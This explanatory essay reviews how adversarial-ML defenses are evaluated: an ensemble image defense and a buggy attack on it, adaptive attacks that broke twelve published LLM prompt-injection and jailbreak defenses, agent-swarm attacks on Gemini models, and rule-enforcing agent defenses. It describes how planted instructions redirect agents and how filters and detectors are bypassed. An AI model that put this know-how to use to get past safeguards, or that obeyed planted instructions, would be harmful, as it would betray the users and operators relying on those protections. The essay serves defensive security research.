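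Nobody appears to have identified a defense that reviewers rejected for a suspected weakness and that later survived serious independent attacks. This could mean that false rejections are rare, or that few people bother to attack a rejected paper. Experts could test this directly by attacking a random sample of 50 rejected defenses from ICLR's public records. At two days per defense, this would take a fairly modest 100 days of work. If none of the 50 survived, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the rejected defenses were sound. If five survived, Eykholt and colleagues would have much better evidence than they have now. However, some of the rejected papers have no public code, and a defense that survives two days of attacks might still fail if the experts had more time.

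### A defense modeled on the eye and the auction

The recent history of the ensemble defense shows how both a promising idea and an attack can fail. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) starts from the observation that human eyes constantly make tiny movements and so receive many slightly different versions of the same scene. Its network receives each CIFAR image at four resolutions at once, from 32 pixels across down to 4. Each copy also gets noise, a small shift, and slight changes in contrast and color.

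The second part of the defense uses the network's inner layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes the full network mistake a dog for a car, predictions from the inner layers often still indicate a dog. They trained small classifiers on these layers and combined their scores with a rule called CrossMax. It is based on the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which limits the influence of one extreme bid.

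Suppose that three layers score a picture of a dog and an attacker has completely fooled the third.

| | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Layer 3 (fooled) | 0 | 20 |
| Ordinary average | 3 | 8 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 |

The average gives the wrong answer because of one extreme score. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which gives (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest remaining value for each class, which changes nothing here because both are zero. Finally it takes the middle value for each class, and the dog wins by 0 to −2. (For inner layers, the designers used a chosen rank from the top instead of the middle value.)

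An attacker now has to fool several layers at once. Fort and Lakshminarayanan expected the attacker to have to keep changing targets, since pushing up the decisive score can make a different layer decisive. But this switching also makes the gradient less useful, because it mainly reflects whichever layer is currently decisive. The switching could therefore make adversarial examples rarer or only make them harder to find.

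A large pretrained network with this defense reportedly kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy was comparable to that of the three best models on RobustBench, and its CIFAR-100 accuracy was 5 points higher than the best model's. Light adversarial training raised the two figures to about 78% and 51%.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also had visual evidence. When they altered an image to raise their network's score for a class, the changes tended to look like that class to a person, whereas changes made against an ordinary network look like noise. They proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust.

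The defense was well received. Commenters online called it elegant, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented it as a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on adversarial machine learning. Even *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), the first version of Zhang and colleagues' critical evaluation, describes the meaningful-looking changes as perhaps more convincing than the accuracy figures. But the defense adds random noise, which RobustBench doesn't allow, so the comparison with the leaderboard's best models was doubtful from the start.

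### The attack that went too far

Zhang and colleagues released their first version on November 22, 2024, and reported that their adaptive attack reduced the defense's accuracy to nearly zero. Fort tried to reproduce the result with his own code, which tracked how much each image had changed, but got different results. He then read their code and found an error. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains the error in detail.

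The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the code correctly kept the changes within 8/255 of the image with which that round began. But every round after the first began with the altered image from the round before, when the code should have measured the changes from the original. If $x_0$ is the original image and $x_n$ the result after $n$ rounds, the code guaranteed only that

$$\|x_n-x_0\|_\infty \;\le\; n\cdot\frac{8}{255}.$$

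Fort measured changes of 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds, they could reach 160/255, twenty times the limit of 8/255. One image he published had changed by 83/255 and was visibly distorted. Zhang and colleagues later described the excess as ten times the limit.

After 16 rounds, the faulty code could change pixels by more than half of the brightness range, which is enough to turn every picture into the same gray square. An attack this large can't show whether a defense works, because it could make even the best adversarially trained network look broken.

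Jie Zhang, the first author, confirmed the error by email on December 10, less than three weeks after the report appeared. Florian Tramèr, the senior author, wrote publicly two days later: "This was an unfortunate mistake, sorry about that." The team corrected the attack and published new results in February 2025. The corrected attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. The error had exaggerated the defense's failure, but the defense still lost most of its apparent robustness.

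Fort had argued in January that the defense kept meaningful robustness. He complained that Zhang and colleagues had tested a version from his quick public demonstration, not the much stronger network in the original paper. When he attacked a version of that network with properly limited changes, it kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. This figure is preliminary and only an upper bound. Even if it's right, the defense lost more than half of its reported 48%, which would put it well below the best earlier method's roughly 43% on that dataset.

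Fort also questioned whether all of the successful attacks should count as successes. One attack made the model classify a house as a road, and another made it classify the sea as a mountain. Fort showed both altered pictures to an audience at EPFL, a Swiss university, and asked people to choose from a short list of classes. They mostly agreed with the model. If a change of 8/255 makes a house look like a road to people too, the model hasn't made a mistake that a person would avoid.

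Two pictures and a short list of answers are too little to show how often this happens. Someone would need to show people a random sample of the altered images, mixed with unaltered ones, and let them choose from every class. Even so, this effect probably can't explain most of the failures on CIFAR-10. The best adversarially trained network recognizes more than 70% of CIFAR-10 images under attack at the same limit, so most of the attacked images apparently still contain enough of the original object to identify it.

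### Checking the attackers

Zhang and colleagues made the error even though their team included Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken dozens of defenses between them. If the ensemble defense had been as robust as its designers believed, the faulty attack would still have reduced its accuracy to nearly zero, and a reviewer who trusted the result would have rejected a sound defense. The standard can therefore cause a false rejection even when the reviewer names a specific attack that experts designed.

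However, such errors are easier to catch than weak attacks because an attack's reported success can be checked on particular images. Anyone with the original and altered images can subtract one from the other, check the largest difference, and run the altered image through the defense (several times if the defense is random). Attackers could publish these images with their code. They could also run the same attack on an adversarially trained network with a well-known robust accuracy. If the network's accuracy falls from 44% to nearly zero, the attack almost certainly breaks the rules.

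Nobody has measured how often published attacks contain errors of this kind. Re-evaluations have mostly found mistakes that made attacks too weak, but they were looking for overstated robustness. Researchers are also less likely to question a result they hoped for. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had no obvious reason to distrust the 72% figure, and Zhang and colleagues expected the defense to fail. In each case, someone on the other side found the problem. Defenders can do this only if they get the attack code and have time to read it, which they usually don't when an anonymous reviewer describes the attack in a sentence.

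## What happened when language-model defenses were not held to the standard?

When research on adversarial examples spread from image classifiers to large language models, researchers mostly did not apply the adaptive-attack standard to the new defenses. These defenses address two problems. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a forbidden answer out of the model. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in text the model will read, such as an email or web page, hoping the model will obey them. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, models that can use software tools to do things like send messages or move money.

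Most authors tested these defenses on fixed lists of known attacks. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, found that most work on defending agents used static evaluations. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found much the same in April and added that few evaluations report how often a defense blocks legitimate behavior. This is a partial natural experiment. If the standard had been keeping good empirical defenses from being published, a field that applied it loosely should have published many defenses, and some of them should have held up when someone attacked them properly.

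### The twelve defenses

Nasr and colleagues released such a test in October 2025. They chose twelve well-known defenses of four kinds and followed each defense's original test procedure where they could. Their attacks came from four families: gradient search, reinforcement learning (in which an attacking model improves by trial and error), search in which a language model revises earlier attempts, and human effort. For each defense, they used the methods they thought most likely to work.

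| Kind of defense | Defense | Attack success rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% each |
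| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A secret check | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |

Most of the twelve defenses originally had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's was 2% on AgentDojo, which simulates a workplace where an agent handles email, chat and travel bookings, and some of what it reads contains planted instructions. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had rates as low as 1% on AgentDojo's built-in attacks. The benchmarks differ, so the table doesn't rank the defenses.

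MELON runs each task twice, the second time without the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know this design and 95% when the attacker did, so most of its success came from trying repeatedly and learning from the results. Testing against a fixed list of attacks leaves out both this repeated learning and knowledge of the design.

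The automated attacker sometimes raised its score without achieving the real goal, so the team checked the successful attacks by hand. They had reason to be careful after the bug in the attack on the ensemble defense.

The team also ran a public contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people attempted 40 challenges covering five defenses and ten models, and they beat every challenge. On a subset where the two methods could be compared, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

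But a defense that eventually fails can still slow an attacker down. With MELON switched on, the share of contestants' attempts that fooled one Gemini model fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. The contest wasn't designed to measure this, however. With PromptGuard switched on, the attackers' success rate rose for five of the six models, which a filter could hardly have caused. The rates probably depend a good deal on who tried each challenge and for how long.

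Nasr and colleagues did not choose their twelve defenses at random, and other re-tests found smaller gaps. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight prompt-injection defenses tested. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best static attack with the best adaptive attack on each of several defenses. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% with one small model and by 11.5 points with another. Static tests overstated the defenses' robustness in all of these studies, but attack success doesn't jump from almost nothing to over 90% for every defense and every attacker.

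### Where the twelve appeared

At least six of the twelve had passed review at major conferences: StruQ at USENIX Security, Data Sentinel at IEEE S&P, Circuit Breakers and RPO at NeurIPS, MELON at ICML, and PIGuard at ACL. Companies released some of the others directly, without needing peer review. These included Model Armor from Google, PromptGuard from Meta, and Protect AI from the security company of that name. Nasr and colleagues published their study at USENIX Security in 2026, a year after StruQ appeared there.

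These acceptances contradict the claim that reviewers had made new empirical defenses nearly unpublishable, at least for language models in 2024 and 2025. They fit a milder version of it quite well. Where reviewers asked for less, authors published empirical defenses in the best venues, including the two security conferences where Eykholt and colleagues had counted only four defense papers in 2023.

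At least two of the six defenses had been tested against more than a fixed list of attacks. Data Sentinel's designers reported near-zero failure against attacks they had adapted to it. The original Circuit Breakers paper included an attack on the model's internal representation of the text. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to that attack and raised its success rate to 100%. Both defenses resemble the image defenses of 2020, whose designers had mostly tried adaptive attacks that were too weak.

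### Why language models are harder to test

Authors had reasons other than carelessness for running weak tests, and two position papers describe them. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was presented at ICML. Schwinn and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions in their 2025 paper.

Deciding whether an attack has succeeded is difficult because people disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is harmless. But if a defense filters answers in much the same way as the judge, it can score almost perfectly while missing the same attacks that the judge misses.

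Even a correct count of refusals can mislead. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, studied guardrails, which are filters placed in front of a model. A request can fail because the guardrail blocks it or because the model itself refuses, and most papers credit the total to the guardrail. In one set of 100 disguised requests, the guardrail blocked 28 and the model refused another 34, so the guardrail's share was

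$$\frac{28}{28+34}\approx 45\%.$$

The share fell to zero when the testers sent the requests as images, which this guardrail couldn't read. It rose to 99% when they let the guardrail read the plain request behind the disguise, which no deployed guardrail could do. Readers often can't tell from published results which of these a paper measured.

The second difficulty is that text has no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit used for images. A chatbot should withhold certain answers whatever the input, so the attacker may use any input, and some studies also let the attacker retrain the model. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this removes one of the best ways to detect a weak attack, which is to lift the limit and see whether the attack still fails. An unlimited attack on a language model may fail because nobody has found the right words, so the tester can't tell whether the defense is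 strong or the search was poor.

Automated search is also much weaker. Gradient attacks rely on small steps, and there is no small step from one word to the next. Nasr and colleagues note that one widely used gradient method takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce a string of about twenty word fragments. People often do better, as the contest showed, but most university groups can't recruit 500 contestants and fund prizes. Without a strong automated attack to use in adversarial training, language-model designers have mostly trained on known attacks.

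Schwinn and colleagues predicted that these resource demands would prevent a repeat of what happened with image defenses, where outsiders broke dozens of published methods. Nasr and colleagues proved them wrong within the year, but that team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which supports the point about resources.

Companies also make re-testing harder by changing their models without notice. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, add that most teams with strong automated attackers keep the code private for fear of misuse. They found only one reproducible open-source attacker, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against a Gemini model with its usual protections. A small laboratory may therefore be unable to download a serious adaptive attack, or afford to build one, when a reviewer asks for it.

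The two position papers recommend narrower problems. Schwinn and colleagues suggest, for example, training a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. The designers then know that a successful attack exists, and anyone can check whether an attacker has found it. Rando and colleagues want authors to state whether they are studying a real security risk or a well-defined scientific question, and reviewers to judge the paper accordingly.

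Schwinn and colleagues also want reviewers to discourage attacks without open-source code and to favor a broad set of documented attacks. This would make results comparable, but it could push authors back toward static evaluation, because an attack designed for one new defense can't already belong to a standard set. They still call adaptive attacks crucial. RobustBench dealt with the same problem by admitting only defenses that its standard package could test reliably, but no package that reliable exists for language models. *PIArena* (2026) is a step toward one. It tests eight published defenses on one platform and includes an attack that changes its strategy as it goes.

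### Are the models getting safer?

Rando and colleagues argue in their title that the field is making no progress, and they respond to several objections. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. Rando and colleagues concede that this may be right. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a classifier must still recognize a cat, while a chatbot never has to explain how to build a bomb. They reply that a person can split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts, so it is hard to define what a chatbot must never explain and even harder to test whether it complies.

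A more practical objection is that companies don't need perfect models if they surround them with enough filters and monitoring. The paper accepts that such layers have protected users but warns that outsiders can't properly examine a complicated, secret system. Schwinn and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They list input and output filters as a new opportunity because a filter can examine the meaning of a chatbot's answer, while an image classifier's one-word answer contains too little to examine.

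The best-supported objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues concede that this is generally true, but they distinguish average attacks from worst-case attacks and say there has been barely any progress against the worst case.

Figures that Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 4.5 illustrate the difference. As Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, report them, an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a hundred attempts would have succeeded

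$$1-(1-0.047)^{100}\approx 99\%$$

of the time. The real figure is lower, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others. Still, a rate that looks reassuring for one attempt is poor protection against somebody who can try all day.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide newer evidence relevant to both sides. They built 100 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make an agent take one specific, harmless action that the user hadn't asked for. Teams of AI agents attacked the model, sharing notes and making up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the model resisted every attempt.

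| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% to 9% | 1% to 5% | 1% |

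The Gemini models improved greatly in every column. Their resistance to a persistent, adaptive attacker rose from 1% to 66%, which is more than a gain against average attacks, so "no progress" is too strong for this series of models. For the last Gemini model in the table, a tester who had only the weaker attacker would have reported perfect resistance, but the stronger attacker broke a third of the scenarios. Like other such figures, these are upper bounds on resistance. They were measured with Google's protections outside the model switched off, and a model might resist a harmful action more firmly than a harmless one.

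### Defenses that faced adaptive attacks from the start

By 2026 some authors were again treating adaptive tests as necessary, and *Revisiting JBShield* calls them a prerequisite for credible safety claims. But the practice was far from universal. A September 2026 review, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, still lists limited adaptive evaluation of defenses among the weaknesses of the studies it covers. The defenses that held up best under adaptive tests don't depend on the model's judgment.

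*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defenses for secrets stored in a model's instructions. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The one that held used an ordinary program to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The result is impressive, but the task was narrow, since a program can look for a known secret much more easily than it can recognize a harmful answer.

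*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a proof with an empirical defense. The proof shows that text from an untrusted source can't authorize an action. In an adaptive test, attackers made only 12 attempts to authorize one, and all failed. The empirical defense tries to stop untrusted text from changing the model's task or style, and its success rate fell from 94% on static attacks to 87% on adaptive ones. The attacks that got through produced things like an unwanted translation or a haiku. The 7-point drop is small compared with the drops in the twelve-defense study, but the designers ran this test themselves, with a fairly small model as the attacker.

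Progent, a defense for agents, checks every action against written rules about which tools the agent may use and how. Its weak point is the language model that writes and updates those rules. Progent's designers had attacked that part themselves, with success rates between about 0.5% and 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues independently repeated the test on a small open model. Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

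The adapted attack did worse than the standard one, so it may have been weak. An attacker who knows about the defense could always use the standard attack instead, which makes that attack's 4.2% the more informative figure. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result a single small data point. They work for a security company that builds tools of this type. In their test, Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about fifteen times as many calls to the model.

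CaMeL, another system of this type, records where each piece of data came from and checks that record before the agent acts. Its designers include Carlini and Tramèr. On AgentDojo, it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without the defense, and no injection succeeded within its threat model. The attacks were static, but the designers also looked for weaknesses and published two ways information could still leak. CaMeL isn't designed to stop injections that only change what the model writes, for example by making a summary misleading.

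These designs give up some generality for a property that a program can check, much as certified defenses for images do. They also suggest that some defenses can survive adaptive testing. But nobody has yet given them the sustained independent attack that the twelve received, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of the impressive figures for this class come from static benchmarks.

### AI agents as testers

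The standard would be easier to meet if AI agents could carry out the attacks. The first attempt to measure this ability, a benchmark called *AutoAdvExBench*, used image defenses. To build it, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them to 211 varied defenses with public code. Most of the code still wouldn't run after a few hours' work, and they ended up with 46 usable papers. Each agent receives a paper and its code and must produce images that fool the defense.

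In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defenses. In the ICML 2025 version, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% by itself, and a group of agents together broke 37%. The group broke 87% of the tidy versions written as exercises for students. These scores come from mid-2025 models, and later models are much better at programming.

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents more than 30 published attack programs and asked for better ones. The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas, but their best program succeeded every time against a large version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. Panfilov and colleagues argue that this kind of automated search should become the minimum test for any new defense.

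An agent that breaks a defense gives the reviewer a specific attack to show the authors, which Eykholt and colleagues say reviewers fail to provide. An agent's failure is much weaker evidence that the defense works, because results depend heavily on which agent is attacking. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) ran three leading models as attackers against leading models as defenders. Attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time on the first try, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time after 15 rounds, depending on the defender. Together, the three attackers found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successes as the best one found alone.

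A defense that passes such a test can also fail a year later, even if it hasn't changed, because attackers have improved. Gemini 4 Argon's drop from 100% to 87% came entirely from a better attacker. Authors with access only to last year's models would therefore be reporting robustness against last year's attackers. Cheap agents lower the cost of a basic adaptive test, but it is still unclear how much testing is enough.

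### What else changed

Language models differ from image classifiers in too many ways to attribute the failures of 2025 to the missing standard alone. The problem was new, and image researchers also used weak tests in their early years, before anyone had built good attacks. Some authors probably ran static tests because they had no better tool, in which case a strict reviewer would have blocked the paper without improving it.

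The boom in publications has other explanations. Far more people work on language models than ever worked on adversarial images, and companies need protection for products they already sell. That demand leads to new defenses regardless of what reviewers think. It also gives some of the people who test defenses a stake in the results. Schwinn and colleagues mention the commercial interests of safety startups.

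The high failure rate doesn't prove that the standard would have helped, because the original evaluations of most image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had included an adaptive attack. A fair comparison would need language-model defenses from the same years, some with serious adaptive tests and some without, and an outside team to attack both groups. Nobody appears to have done this. The closest comparison is between the twelve defenses and the designs that enforce rules outside the model, but those groups differ in how they work as well as in how their designers tested them.

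Eykholt and colleagues could find some support in what came next. According to Narisetty and colleagues, researchers turned to enforcement outside the model after defenses inside it had failed, so the field may have learned from the published failures. But CaMeL and Progent both appeared in the spring of 2025, about six months before the twelve-defense study, so any lesson their designers drew came from earlier breaks. No one could learn from those breaks until attackers published them, and a near-zero attack success rate on a static test would have suggested that the defenses worked.
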